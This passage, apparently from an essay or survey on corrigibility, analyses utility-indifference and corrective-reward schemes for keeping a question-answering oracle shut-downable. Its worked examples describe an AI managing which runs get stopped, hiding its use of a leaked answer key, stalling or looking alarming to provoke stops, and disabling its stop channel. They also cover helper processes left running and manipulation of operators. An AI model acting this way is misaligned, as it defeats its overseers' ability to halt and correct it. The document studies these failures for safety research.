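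Theorem 4 shows that the agent would give up nothing to change the chance of a stop, but it may still change that chance for other reasons. If a method that the operator cannot watch were right 0.801 of the time, the oracle would choose it over the careful method, which is right 0.8 of the time. Carey describes a game in which the AI can bypass the state where people are able to shut it down. If it is shut down, it receives the reward it would have expected from that state onwards. When the detour slightly reduces the AI's expected reward, it stays on the main route, and people can stop it if its reward function is faulty. When the detour slightly increases that reward, perhaps because the AI can put the button's hardware to other uses, it always takes the detour, and no human strategy has a positive expected result. Carey calls this brittle, which seems fair because whether the operator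 keeps control depends on the sign of a tiny difference that nobody designed.

### Rescaling worlds that share a history

Armstrong had obtained the same cancellation in his 2010 report, with one utility function instead of two. He considers complete possible worlds, each with a utility u, and a chance event X. For the oracle, X is the event that the quantum measurement started by the operator's button halts the computation.

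The construction sorts the worlds into sets, so that all the worlds in a set have the same history up to the measurement. One set, for example, contains the worlds in which the oracle worked carefully, found the question easy and then saw the operator press the button. Each set E has a part E₁, where the measurement halts the oracle, and a part E₀, where it lets the oracle finish. Let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by probability. The new utility v equals u for every world in E₀. For every world in E₁ it is

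v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

On the easy question, U(E₀) is 0.95. U(E₁) is 0 because a halted oracle has no answer to grade. The compensation for each halted world is therefore 0.95. For a hard question, it is 0.65.

Under v, the two outcomes are equally good because the average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), which is also its average over E₀. This balance must also last as the agent learns more, which it did not with a flat payment. Armstrong argues that it does, because all the worlds in a set look identical until the measurement. Any evidence that arrives before then either rules out the whole set or leaves the whole set possible. It cannot remove only the halted worlds, so the balance within every surviving set is intact.

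The formula adds the same amount to the utility of every world in E₁, which preserves the differences between them. Suppose the grader gives a halted run 0.3 if its notes are usable and 0 if they aren't, and half of halted runs leave usable notes. On the easy question, U(E₁) is then 0.15, and the formula adds 0.8 to every halted world. A run with usable notes gets 1.1 and a run without them gets 0.8. A halted oracle can therefore score more than it would for a perfect answer, but the average is still 0.95, and only the average counts before the measurement.

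A later paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), mentions a more direct method. Each world in which the oracle is halted gets the utility of the world that differs from it only in the result of the measurement. An interrupted oracle would receive 1 if it would have answered correctly and 0 if not. Nobody can know which without finishing the computation, and Armstrong suggests that the averages may be easier to use in practice.

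The sets can be coarse at first. Before the halfway point, the oracle cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, so it can use a single set with an average of 0.8. When it later learns to distinguish them, it can split the set and use averages of 0.95 and 0.65. Armstrong proves that splitting the set never invalidates the earlier calculation, provided that X is independent of everything before it. A measurement meets this condition once it is under way, but an operator's decision on its own usually does not, because she may be more willing to stop the oracle on hard questions. Armstrong also sees the coarse version as a check for people, who can sort the worlds into whatever groups they can recognise and confirm that the halted and unhalted worlds in each group have the same average utility.

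### The corrective reward

The 2010 rescaling changes how an agent values an event. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong applies the same idea to a change in the agent's goals, which could be a stop. When an agent that maximises u receives a signal to switch to v, its utility becomes v, minus the expected value of v given the switch (the penalty), plus the expected value of u if there had been no switch (the bonus). Armstrong proves that the agent maximises u until the signal, maximises v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

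One of his lemmas concerns an agent that can raise the expected value of u by an amount A now, or by an amount B if it waits, but knows that its utility will change before the wait is over. It acts now only if A is larger than B, so if B is larger, it waits and never acts at all. For the oracle, A could be the 0.7 from a hurried answer and B the 0.8 from a careful one. It chooses the careful answer, even if it is nearly sure that the operator will stop it first.

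Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this into a single payment at the time of the change. They call it a corrective reward. The agent has a reward R up to time t and a reward R′ after it. If h is the history just after the change, the agent receives

C(h) = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h).

V*(R, h) is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from h under the old reward function. V(R′, h) is the agent's expected reward from h under the new one, given the policy it will actually follow. Let R be the oracle's score and R′ the utility for halting used above, which is 1 if the oracle halts and 0 if it does not. C is then 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 on an easy question and 0.65 − 1 = −0.35 on a hard one. The oracle halts and receives 1 + C, which is 0.95 or 0.65 respectively.

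Theorem 17 in their paper has two parts. After the change, the agent's behaviour is optimal for R′. This is immediate, because the agent has already received C and nothing it does can alter it. Before the change, its behaviour is optimal for R. To prove this, they write down what the agent expects in total at some earlier history:

E[V(R′, h)] + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R′, h)] = E[V*(R, h)],

where each average runs over the histories h that it might have reached by the time of the change. The new reward cancels, and the agent can only improve its total by reaching histories from which R could be earned. At the concert from their paper, a robot whose goal changes from checking ages to selling drinks would stop handing out extra wristbands in advance, because the corrective reward removes everything it stood to gain from them.

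Suppose the designers stop every run just after the halfway point, and the oracle knows this. It receives 0.95 for half of the questions and 0.65 for the others, so a careful first half is worth 0.8. If a careless first half reduced both figures by 0.1, it would be worth 0.7. The oracle therefore works carefully towards an answer it knows it will never give. The adjustment term would not work here because it uses the average over runs that nobody stops, and there are none. V* can still be calculated, because the continuation it values does not have to take place.

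The two methods can also give different compensation for the same interruption. Suppose the oracle rushes and the operator stops it early, when returning to careful work could still have given it a 0.75 chance of being right. The adjustment term credits it with 0.7, the value of a rushed run that nobody stops. The corrective reward credits it with 0.75, the value of the best continuation. Under the corrective reward, rushing is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.7025, which is still well below the value of careful work.

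Theorem 17 assumes a change at a fixed time, but an operator may stop the oracle at any step or not at all. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not prove this case, but their reasoning extends to it if one works backwards from the answer. At the last step before the answer, the oracle expects the same total whether or not the operator stops it, so her decision doesn't affect the value of reaching that step. That value is therefore the same as it would be without an operator, and so is the value of each earlier step, back to the first. The argument requires that the operator know nothing about the oracle's chances that the oracle doesn't also know. For example, if she stops a run because she knows that the question contains a misprint, being stopped is evidence about the score.

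All three constructions reduce to one formula, which appears in the short forum post *Indifference and compensatory rewards*. To change an agent from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁ without giving it a reason to resist or cause the change, its designers compensate it with V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁), where V is the agent's own valuation. This compensation can be negative. The stalling oracle in the first section, which expected −4 from finishing, would also receive −4 if interrupted, so it would gain nothing by stalling.

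### Why the oracle still obeys

The oracle is indifferent to whether the operator presses the stop button, but once the button is pressed, it prefers halting to going on. If it has worked carefully up to then, the adjustment is −0.2 whatever it does next. Halting therefore gives it 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while continuing to compute gives it 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Delivering a late answer adds nothing, because the score no longer applies. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is best, so after a stop the oracle behaves exactly as it would if it were maximizing U_S alone. *Corrigibility* states this result as Theorem 3.

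The result depends on the oracle receiving the adjustment regardless of what it does after the stop. If a designer instead offered 0.8 for halting and kept grading any answer the oracle still delivered, halting and finishing would be worth the same, and the utility would not favour either. Carey raises this as a general difficulty, since a system kept exactly indifferent will often have no defined preferred action. A separate utility for behaviour after the stop breaks the tie.

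The compensation also has to be fixed when the oracle is stopped. If it could still rise afterwards, for example because the designers recalculated the oracle's chances from its most recent computation, the oracle would have a reason to keep working. Holtman avoids this by adding his correction to the reward only once, in the first step after the button press, and calculating it from the state of the world at that moment. Later steps earn only the shutdown reward. In his simulations this eliminated the factory agent's lobbying, even when a single act of lobbying could move the button press by five time steps. The agent built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones after people pressed the button.

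### What the designers have to supply

The formulas only work if the designers can define the stopping event precisely. "The operator wants the oracle to stop" is too vague, and even a button press is hard to specify for a machine that represents the world as physical states. Armstrong simplifies the problem by defining only a random process between the button and the shutdown, such as the quantum measurement, which very rarely blocks the signal. In his version a blocked signal is not sent again, so the agent can actually carry on, and that case has a definite value. An oracle built this way would occasionally finish a run against the operator's wishes, though the chance can be tiny.

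Calculating the compensation requires an estimate, for every history at which a stop might arrive, of the score the oracle would expect if it finished. Nobody could write all these estimates down in advance. An operator could supply a figure when she presses the button, but Holtman points out that the agent would then have a reason to lobby her for a higher one. For example, an oracle could make its work look nearly complete to raise its compensation. He credits Armstrong with the alternative of having the agent calculate the figure itself when the button is pressed.

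Having the oracle calculate the compensation also means that the figures come from its own model of the world, which Armstrong and O'Rourke require even where that model is mistaken. If the oracle believes it has a 0.9 chance of being right and the designers know the true figure is 0.8, compensation of 0.8 still leaves it expecting to lose by being stopped. But the oracle's estimates may be wrong in ways that reward it, and Armstrong acknowledged in 2010 that delegating the task to the AI is potentially dangerous. His main reassurance was that the rule is simple enough for people to check, even if the utility it operates on is not.

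The estimates must meet two technical conditions. First, the expected values must be finite, which Armstrong ensures by requiring bounded utilities. A score between 0 and 1 meets this condition, but a squared error can grow without limit, so the designers may have to cap it. Second, if the bonus is an average over runs without a stop, the oracle must regard both being stopped and not being stopped as possible. *Human Control* (2023), which states utility indifference as an algorithm, similarly requires the agent's initial beliefs to give nonzero probability to every instruction a person might send.

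Finally, the oracle needs a rule for what to do after it is stopped. Soares and colleagues warn that this is a hard problem in its own right. A machine constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of its cranes at once, but making everything safe first might keep it active for days. They treat a system on a single computer that has had little contact with the outside world as by far the easiest case, since it could save its state to disk and turn off the power. Most oracles would be close to this case, but the rule would still have to settle whether the operator receives a half-written answer and whether processes the oracle has started elsewhere count as part of it.

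*Human Control* uses a simple rule, a penalty of k for anything other than shutting down. It proves that some value of k is sufficient under several conditions. One is that the agent must still be able to obey when the instruction comes, whatever it did beforehand. The compensation does not ensure this, because it gives the oracle no reason to keep its stop mechanism working. If the operator's button cuts the power to everything the oracle runs on, the oracle has no decision to make after the stop. The designers can then set the shutdown utility to zero, and the compensation is the score the oracle expected from finishing.

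## When the oracle gains by influencing the trigger

With the compensation described in the previous section, the oracle will not give up anything to make stops rarer or more frequent. But it can still gain by changing which of its runs are stopped. The adjustment term f(a) gives a stopped oracle the average score of the runs that nobody stopped, so the oracle can raise that average by getting its low-scoring runs stopped. It can also gain by avoiding situations in which anyone could stop it.

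### The coin and the mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an agent that watches a coin toss. Its normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It also has a shutdown button and the adjustment term.

If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But if it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. Because of the adjustment term, the agent also gets 10 when the button is pressed. It therefore values building the arm at 10, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

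This is managing the news, because the arm has no effect on the coin and only keeps bad results out of the average that sets the compensation.

A short formula gives the size of the gain. Let p be the share of runs that end in a stop, s₀ the average score of the other runs, and s₁ the average score that the stopped runs would have earned if they had continued. Without any stops, the average would be (1 − p)s₀ + ps₁. The adjustment term makes it s₀, so the difference is

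s₀ − [(1 − p)s₀ + ps₁] = p(s₀ − s₁).

For the coin, this is 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. The gain is zero if good and bad runs are equally likely to be stopped, as they are with a random draw.

### Hard questions that run long

An oracle can do the same with a monitor that stops long computations. Suppose the monitor halts any run that reaches ten minutes, and careful work takes four minutes on an easy question and nine on a hard one. As before, the two kinds of question are equally common, and the oracle is right with probability 0.95 on easy ones and 0.65 on hard ones. If it works carefully on every question, it always finishes in time and its expected score is 0.8.

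Before it starts, however, the oracle can decide to keep rechecking its work on hard questions until the monitor halts it. Only runs on easy questions then finish, and their average score is 0.95. The adjustment term credits the stopped runs with 0.95 too, so the oracle's expected value rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

The gain is smaller if only some of the hard runs end in a stop:

| Share of hard runs stopped | Value to the oracle | Correct answers per 1,000 questions |
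|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 638 |
| 0.9 | 0.923 | 508 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 475 |

The oracle's value rises as the number of correct answers falls. An operator who prefers no answer to a doubtful one might not object, since the number of wrong answers also falls, from 200 to 25. But the oracle ignores her preferences and would follow the same rule even if every missing answer were a disaster for her.

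Soares and colleagues warn that the outcome the agent hopes for can be arbitrarily unlikely, which leads it to take wild gambles. Suppose the oracle has a method that solves one question in a hundred with certainty and fails on the rest. If it stalls whenever the method fails, every answer it gives is correct, so it values the approach at 1. The oracle prefers this approach to careful work, even though it produces only 10 correct answers per thousand questions, while careful work produces 800.

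An agent with no time limit to exploit may have to get people to press the button. Soares and colleagues point out that it could commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that somebody shuts it down. An oracle could do a milder version of this by filling its working with alarming text whenever a question turns out to be hard.

### What the oracle knows when the stop comes

The remedy in the footnote by Soares and colleagues, a separate correction for every partial history, works in the time-limit example. By the time the monitor halts a hard run, the oracle has learned that the question is hard, so the compensation is the average over unstopped runs in which it learned the same thing, which is 0.65. Stalling on hard questions is then worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.8, the same as answering them.

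This remedy fails if the trigger depends on something the oracle has not yet observed. Suppose people have rated the difficulty of every question, and only the monitor can read the ratings. Five minutes into a run, the monitor stops the oracle on 99 per cent of the questions rated hard and none of those rated easy. If the oracle works out the difficulty during those five minutes, the compensation matches what it knows, and its expected value is 0.8.

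Now suppose it postpones the step that would reveal the difficulty. At the five-minute mark, its history is the same for easy and hard questions, so the compensation is the same too. Almost all the runs that continue past the mark are easy. Their average score, and therefore the compensation, is

(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.005 × 0.65) / 0.505 ≈ 0.947.

The oracle does better by staying ignorant. It would still do better if the delay reduced its accuracy by 0.1 on every question, because about 0.847 is more than 0.8.

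Designers could prevent this by limiting the monitor to information the oracle also has. This would severely restrict a human operator, who is useful partly because she knows things the oracle doesn't.

### Stops that follow good news

The incentive reverses if the stops happen on the best runs. If an arm already presses the agent's button on heads, the button stays up only after tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises the expected value to 5. Soares and colleagues add that people can have the same effect as the arm. If they would shut an agent down after it received very good news, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency in them.

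For an oracle, the good news might be a leaked answer key. Suppose it finds the key in its reading material for one question in ten, and can then be certain of a correct answer. On other questions, its chance of answering correctly is 0.8. The operator stops every run in which she sees the oracle using the key. If the compensation is a single average over unstopped runs, the oracle expects 0.8 when it uses the key openly. If it leaves the key out of its visible working, it expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so it hides its use of the key.

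A history-based payment removes this incentive. The oracle knows about the key before the operator stops it, so the payment makes a stop worth 1. But the designers have to accept giving full marks for an answer the oracle would have copied.

This case matters more for safety than the stalling does. People want a stop button because they don't fully trust the score, and if the score is faulty, a high-scoring run may be one they urgently need to stop.

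### Two meanings of "without the stop"

Compensation should replace the score the oracle would have received without the stop. That could mean the average score of runs that weren't stopped, or the score this particular run would have reached if something had blocked the stop. When the rated-difficulty monitor halts a hard question, the average is about 0.95, but the run itself would have scored 0.65.

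The forum post *Translation counterfactual* calls the two approaches evidential and causal. An agent that uses the evidential approach behaves as though nothing it does can change the initial probability of a press. Another forum post, *All the indifference designs*, explains that this goes wrong because the agent ignores lost probability, so it will make an outcome rarer if that makes the outcome much more rewarding. The method that solves one question in a hundred is an extreme example.

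Soares and colleagues compare the behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how well things tend to go for those who take it, whether or not the action causes the outcome. Someone who reasoned this way might avoid doctors because people who visit doctors are more often ill. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove the problem, but leave the details to later work.

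In the notation above, the change gives a stopped oracle s₁ instead of s₀. Its total is then (1 − p)s₀ + ps₁, the average score it would have earned if nobody had stopped any run. The oracle cannot raise this average by choosing which runs end early. The agent expects 5 with or without the arm. The oracle that postpones learning the difficulty expects 0.8, minus any accuracy it loses through the delay, because the stop itself now counts as evidence that the question is hard.

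Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward can work like this, because it is determined by a history that can include the stop. An oracle stopped while stalling on a hard question then receives the 0.65 it could still have earned.

The drawback is that s₁ is harder to measure than s₀. The designers can grade only the runs that finish, because a stopped run has no answer. If the monitor stops nearly all the hard questions, they have almost no evidence of how well the oracle does on them, which is the figure they need. They also have to specify how the world continues after a blocked stop, including what the operator does when she notices that the oracle is still running.

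*All the indifference designs* also mentions a simpler idea, penalizing the oracle for changing the probability of a press. In the running example, rushing lowers that probability by 0.2 and gains the oracle 0.065, so a penalty of more than 0.325 per unit of change would deter rushing. However, a penalty on the overall rate doesn't stop the oracle from changing what a press reveals about the run. If the operator would normally stop a quarter of all runs, the oracle can arrange for her to stop half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. The overall rate is still a quarter, so the oracle incurs no penalty, and its value is 0.85.

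### Stopping a reference program instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the name "policy counterfactual" for their method of replacing the real stop with a hypothetical one under a fixed default policy, π₀. If s is the state of the world at the start and h is the agent's history, the probability of the hypothetical stop is

I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(stop | s, π₀),

where the sum runs over the possible starting states. The agent can learn more about the starting state, but it cannot change it. Nor can it change what the default policy would have led to. Its expected value for I_Y is therefore the same whatever it does, which makes the hypothetical stop unriggable.

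The default policy doesn't have to be a good one. In the concert example, checking everybody's ID has an expected reward of −1, but a robot scored using that policy as the default gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

For the oracle, the default policy could be a simple reference program. Suppose the operator would stop that program on 40 per cent of hard questions and 10 per cent of easy ones. The oracle receives a constant c weighted by I_Y, and its score weighted by 1 − I_Y. On a question it knows to be hard, answering is worth 0.4c + 0.6 × 0.65, while stalling until the time runs out is worth 0.4c. The oracle therefore gains nothing by stalling, whatever the value of c.

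This requires the designers to run a second computation for each question, or to model how the operator would have reacted to one. If the operator also halts the real oracle, the oracle loses the part of its score that the formula still counts, so it again has an incentive to prevent the halt. The method therefore suits only stops that depend on the question, for example when the question contains a misprint or asks for something forbidden.

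### A button that occasionally fails

For people who want real control over the agent, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the causal counterfactual. It uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀. The probability of Y₁ must never exceed the lowest probability of a stop that the agent could achieve by any policy, and the probability of Y₀ must never exceed the lowest probability of no stop. With R₁ as the reward for behaviour after a stop and R₀ as the ordinary reward, the agent maximises

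I_Y₀ R₀ + I_Y₁ R₁.

Each event must be independent of the reward it multiplies, and the agent must never be able to rule out both events. Under these conditions, the agent maximises R₁ once a stop is certain and R₀ once it is certain that no stop will come. At the concert, the events come from the random ID checks. Drinks count only when they go to people the human has checked. The robot usually cannot tell who those people are, so it treats everyone correctly.

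The forum post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes and then criticises a version with a button. A hidden three-sided die determines what the button does. With a small probability ε, a mechanism prevents the button from going down, and with the same probability, a mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally, but those runs contribute nothing to the agent's utility. The agent can see whether the button went down but not how the die landed.

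Suppose the oracle's utility gives equal weight to its score in blocked runs and to halting correctly in forced ones, and ε is 0.001. Careful work is worth 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0009, while rushing is worth 0.00085. Neither figure depends on how likely the operator is to press the button, because pressing it has no effect in the runs that count. Managing the news also fails, because a blocked run on a hard question still counts toward the average.

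As a side effect, the agent prefers to postpone important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed. An oracle might delay its main computation until the operator can no longer stop it.

The post's first objection is that the agent acts as if a person's intention to press the button were unconnected to whether the button gets pressed, so it would accept bets that make sense only if that were true. Soares and colleagues make a similar complaint about Armstrong's original method, in which the button works except in rare cases when the signal fails. Suppose the signal fails once in a million presses, and somebody offers the agent a bet that gains it 1 unit of utility if the signal fails and loses it 1,000 if the signal gets through. Armstrong's formula gives halted runs the average utility of runs in which the signal failed. The bet raises that average by 1, so the agent accepts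 it, even though its expected loss after a press is nearly 1,000.

An oracle that only answers questions has no money to bet, but some choices about its work, like whether to save its notes, resemble such a bet. With the hidden die, a forced stop is no more likely when the operator reaches for the button than at any other moment, so the oracle has no reason to save its notes when it sees her reach for it.

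The second and more serious objection, which the post credits to Yudkowsky, is that people whose button fails don't behave like people who never wanted to press it. They try something else, such as bombs in the post's example. The agent's utility counts the runs in which its button failed, so it has a reason to discourage such attempts, for example by manipulating people psychologically. *All the indifference designs* credits Yudkowsky and the researcher Jessica Taylor with the general point that the rare event compares a successful press with an unsuccessful one, while designers want to compare a press with a decision not to press.

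The effect on the oracle can be large. Suppose the operator finds that her button has failed and cuts the power nine times out of ten. In blocked runs, careful work is worth

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62,

and rushing is worth

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.6685.

The oracle rushes, as it did without compensation. Careful work scores higher than rushing only if the operator lets the oracle continue after at least about 40 per cent of failed presses. She could promise to do this, but the forum post calls such instructions brittle and unrealistic, and it is hard to see why someone alarmed enough to press the button would then let the oracle continue.

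An oracle's designers, unlike a robot's, could make a blocked stop look like a real one, because the operator sees the oracle only through a screen. The text would freeze and the screen would show that the run had halted, but the run would continue out of sight until an automatic grader had scored and deleted the answer. The operator would have no reason to cut the power, and careful work would be worth 0.8 again.

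The operator would have to accept a button that sometimes gives her false information on the runs she found alarming. If ten runs in a thousand should be stopped and the button fails once in a thousand presses, about one in every 100,000 runs will continue when it should have stopped. The designers can make failures rarer, but that leaves them fewer finished runs for learning what stopped runs would have scored. And if the operator knows how the button works, she may cut the power after every press to be safe, which restores the oracle's original incentive to rush.

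A later proposal applies the random intervention to people's wish to press the button instead of to the button itself. *Stop button towards a causal solution* includes the objection that such an AI could lock the doors to its button and encase the button in shielding. The AI gives weight only to wishes caused by the random intervention, and the people outside want to press the button for ordinary reasons. An operator alarmed by an oracle's working also has an ordinary reason, so the oracle might have no incentive to let her stop it.

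### Steering around the stopping point

None of these repairs prevents the oracle from choosing a method that the operator cannot watch, if that method is slightly more accurate.

Carey's game with the detour around the shutdown point is an example of how small the advantage can be. The AI can collect a sure reward of 1 for its makers, or go on to a final step worth either 2 or −50 to them, with equal probability. One AI in ten has a sign error and values the −50 outcome at +54. The compensation for a shutdown is the value the AI expects from continuing, which is either 2 or 54.

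If the detour leaves the AI 0.01 worse off, the AI stays on the main route. Its makers can then tell it to take the sure reward and shut it down if it goes on anyway, which gives them an expected value of 0.9. If the detour leaves the AI 0.01 better off, a faulty AI goes around the button. The makers then lose 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to their expected value. The other 95 per cent of cases are worth at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9, so the total is negative whatever the makers do.

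The compensation fails because it applies only after the AI has reached the stopping point. It makes shutdown and continuation equally good from there, but it doesn't affect whether going there was the best choice.

A higher payment for being stopped would make the method the operator can watch more attractive to the oracle. Suppose this method has a 0.25 chance of being stopped and a 0.8 chance of being right if it finishes, while a method she cannot watch has a 0.801 chance of being right. The two methods are worth the same to the oracle when the payment c satisfies 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25c = 0.801, so c is 0.804. That is more than the oracle expects from finishing, so it now has a reason to get itself stopped. If looking suspicious gives it a 0.9 chance of being stopped and a 0.78 chance of being right if it finishes, it expects 0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.804 = 0.8016, which is more than it expects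 from either method.

Carey also considers setting the shutdown reward equal to what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown, which would make the AI indifferent between the two. A footnote adds that the AI could defer to people whenever it is indifferent. But it would then defer wherever its actions affected the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. This matters less for an oracle, which has little autonomy anyway. Asking the operator to choose between a watched and an unwatched method would take some of her time, but the oracle could still answer questions.

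Designers could also penalise unwatched methods, which would reproduce the favourable version of Carey's game. Soares and colleagues argue against penalising this sort of behaviour, such as blocking access to a shutdown button. The agent still has the incentive, so it has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

The more direct solution is to run the oracle inside a process that the operator can halt at any moment, which is possible because an oracle does all its work by computing. Every method then passes through stopping points, so the oracle can't choose an unwatched one with an accuracy of 0.801. This works only as long as the whole computation runs inside that process.

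## Why the oracle may let its stop mechanism fail

Compensation gives the oracle no reason to keep its work inside a process that the operator can halt. An oracle that is indifferent to being stopped is also indifferent to whether anyone can stop it, so it will prefer a faulty stop mechanism if that makes its answers even slightly better.

### A small gain outweighs any loss

Soares and colleagues prove this as Theorem 6 of their paper. They compare two actions. The first is better by ε under the normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and the second is better by δ under the shutdown utility function if somebody does. An agent with the adjustment term prefers the first action, however small ε is and however large δ is. The proof takes one line, because by Theorem 4 the agent ranks actions only by their normal utility given no press.

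They give the example of an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. This software could stop the machines safely when someone presses the button. But if this feature takes any extra time or computing power, the agent leaves it out, even if its shutdown utility function severely penalizes leaving the machines running.

For an oracle, the equivalent of the machinery is a helper, a second program that does part of the work on another machine and never receives the stop signal. Suppose the helper raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.80 to 0.81. Let the shutdown utility be 1 if everything halts after a stop and 0 if the helper keeps running. The adjustment term then gives these totals:

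| Method | Value if it finishes | Shutdown utility after a stop | Adjustment | Total after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Helper | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Helper, with a fine of 1,000 | 0.81 | −1,000 | 1,000.81 | 0.81 |

The oracle uses the helper because its expected reward is 0.81 whether or not the operator stops it. A penalty of 1,000 for a running helper makes no difference, because the adjustment term offsets it. Across 1,000 questions, the operator gains seven or eight correct answers, but each of the 250 times she stops the oracle, a helper keeps running.

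Compensation prevents designers from using a fine to deter the oracle from using the helper, though it doesn't create the incentive to use it. An oracle without compensation would use the helper too, since the helper is more accurate in every run that finishes, but a small fine could deter that oracle. With a 0.25 chance of a stop, the helper would be worth 0.75 × 0.81 − 0.25k, while working without it would be worth 0.75 × 0.80, so any fine k above 0.03 would be enough.

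Soares and colleagues argue that this follows from what designers asked for. The designers wanted an agent that, until the button is pressed, behaves exactly like one that only maximises its normal utility, and such an agent would accept any gain in that utility. They also wanted the agent to build only helpers that obey shutdown commands. These requirements conflict whenever making helpers obedient would lower the agent's normal utility, and Soares and colleagues leave open how much utility the agent should give up for that obedience.

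The failure is limited because, after a stop, only the shutdown utility affects the oracle's choices, so the oracle halts everything it still can. A helper that it can stop with one command is harmless if the oracle has time to send the command. Cutting the power, otherwise the simplest way to stop an oracle, prevents it from sending the command and may leave the helper running without anyone knowing.

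### The signal, the helpers and the rule

The oracle may neglect the channel that carries the stop signal. If a small program checks for the signal every second, and switching the program off would free enough computing time to raise accuracy from 0.800 to 0.801, the oracle switches it off. Carey points out that his game with the detour around the shutdown point also describes an AI that can remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. This AI keeps those parts if removing them would leave it slightly worse off, but it removes them for even a slight gain.

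The channel can also fail without the oracle's involvement. An indifferent oracle that notices a loose cable has no reason to mention it. Soares and colleagues want a system to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell its programmers that the button is broken. Thorstad treats repairing and preserving safety measures as a separate matter beyond the shutdown problem he discusses.

The second weak point is that the oracle's helpers may not obey a command to stop. *Human Control* therefore treats an AI system as shut down only when every agent it has created has shut down too, and models the decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself. An oracle could obey the operator at once and still not be fully stopped, because a helper might keep running.

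The compensation rule may not last either if the oracle can rewrite its own code. Armstrong considered this problem in 2010, describing the rule as a filter, F, that turns the original utility u into an adjusted utility v. Applying F to v changes nothing, because v already gives the halted and unhalted worlds the same average utility. He expected an AI with such a utility to replace it only with another that F leaves unchanged. The AI would also find it hard to drop F unnoticed if designers kept F in one central piece of code that was easy to verify.

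Armstrong wrote that this "feels evident", but he gave two ways it could go wrong. The AI might have an outside reason to drop F, for example if another agent had sworn to blow up every AI with such a utility. Or it might keep F but defeat its purpose by giving more value to defection in worlds where the event never comes up. For the oracle, these are the worlds where nobody presses the button, so the quantum measurement behind it never happens.

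The running example somewhat supports his expectation. Under the adjusted utility, careful work is worth 0.8 and rushing is worth 0.7. If the oracle rewrote itself to care only about its plain score, the new version would rush to avoid being stopped. The current oracle would count that as a loss of 0.1, so it has a reason to keep the rule. But if the new version would work carefully anyway, for example because a fixed instruction sets its computing time, the oracle would lose nothing by dropping the rule and might save the computing time that the compensation calculations use.

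In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke noted that their corrective reward isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. The method works by cancelling any expected gain or loss from being stopped, which also leaves the oracle with no incentive to preserve anything that matters only after the stop.

### Leaving part of the fine in place

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a small repair, which is to subtract only a fraction 1 − ε of what the agent expects under its new reward function. The corrective reward becomes

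C(h) = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) V(R′, h).

The total after a stop is then V*(R, h) + εV(R′, h), so the agent keeps a small stake in how well the stop works. They say this would make the corrective reward more stable and that the agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes.

Whether the repair works for the oracle depends on how the designers score a stop. Suppose they give 1 for a complete halt and 0 otherwise. Working without the helper is then worth 0.80 + 0.25ε, and using it is worth 0.81, so ε has to exceed 0.04 for the oracle to prefer working without it. But a complete halt now scores ε more than finishing, so the oracle has a reason to get itself stopped. Looking suspicious is worth 0.78 + 0.9ε, which exceeds the value of working without the helper once ε is above about 0.031, so any ε large enough to rule out the helper also makes the oracle seek interruption.

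Scoring a complete halt as 0 and anything else as −k avoids this. A complete halt is then worth as much as finishing, and using the helper is worth 0.81 − 0.25εk. The part of the penalty that the oracle still incurs, εk, only has to exceed 0.04.

The penalty εk also has an upper limit, because no stop mechanism is perfect. Suppose 5 per cent of stops leave something running for reasons the oracle cannot control. Each stop then carries an average penalty of 0.05εk. If a few reassuring sentences reduce accuracy by 0.001 and cut the chance of a stop from 0.25 to 0.05, the oracle benefits from including them when εk exceeds 0.1. The designers therefore have to keep εk between 0.04 and 0.1, and to do so they would have to know roughly how tempting the helper is and how easily the oracle can sway the operator.

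### When indifference is enough

*Human Control* sets out conditions under which utility indifference gives people adequate control. Its central concept, "shutdown instructability", has three requirements. The agent must shut down properly when told to. It must leave the human vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. And it must be cautious, meaning that people can always shut it down without an overall loss. An agent that made itself indispensable could meet the first two requirements without being cautious, because a vigilant human would rarely want to stop it.

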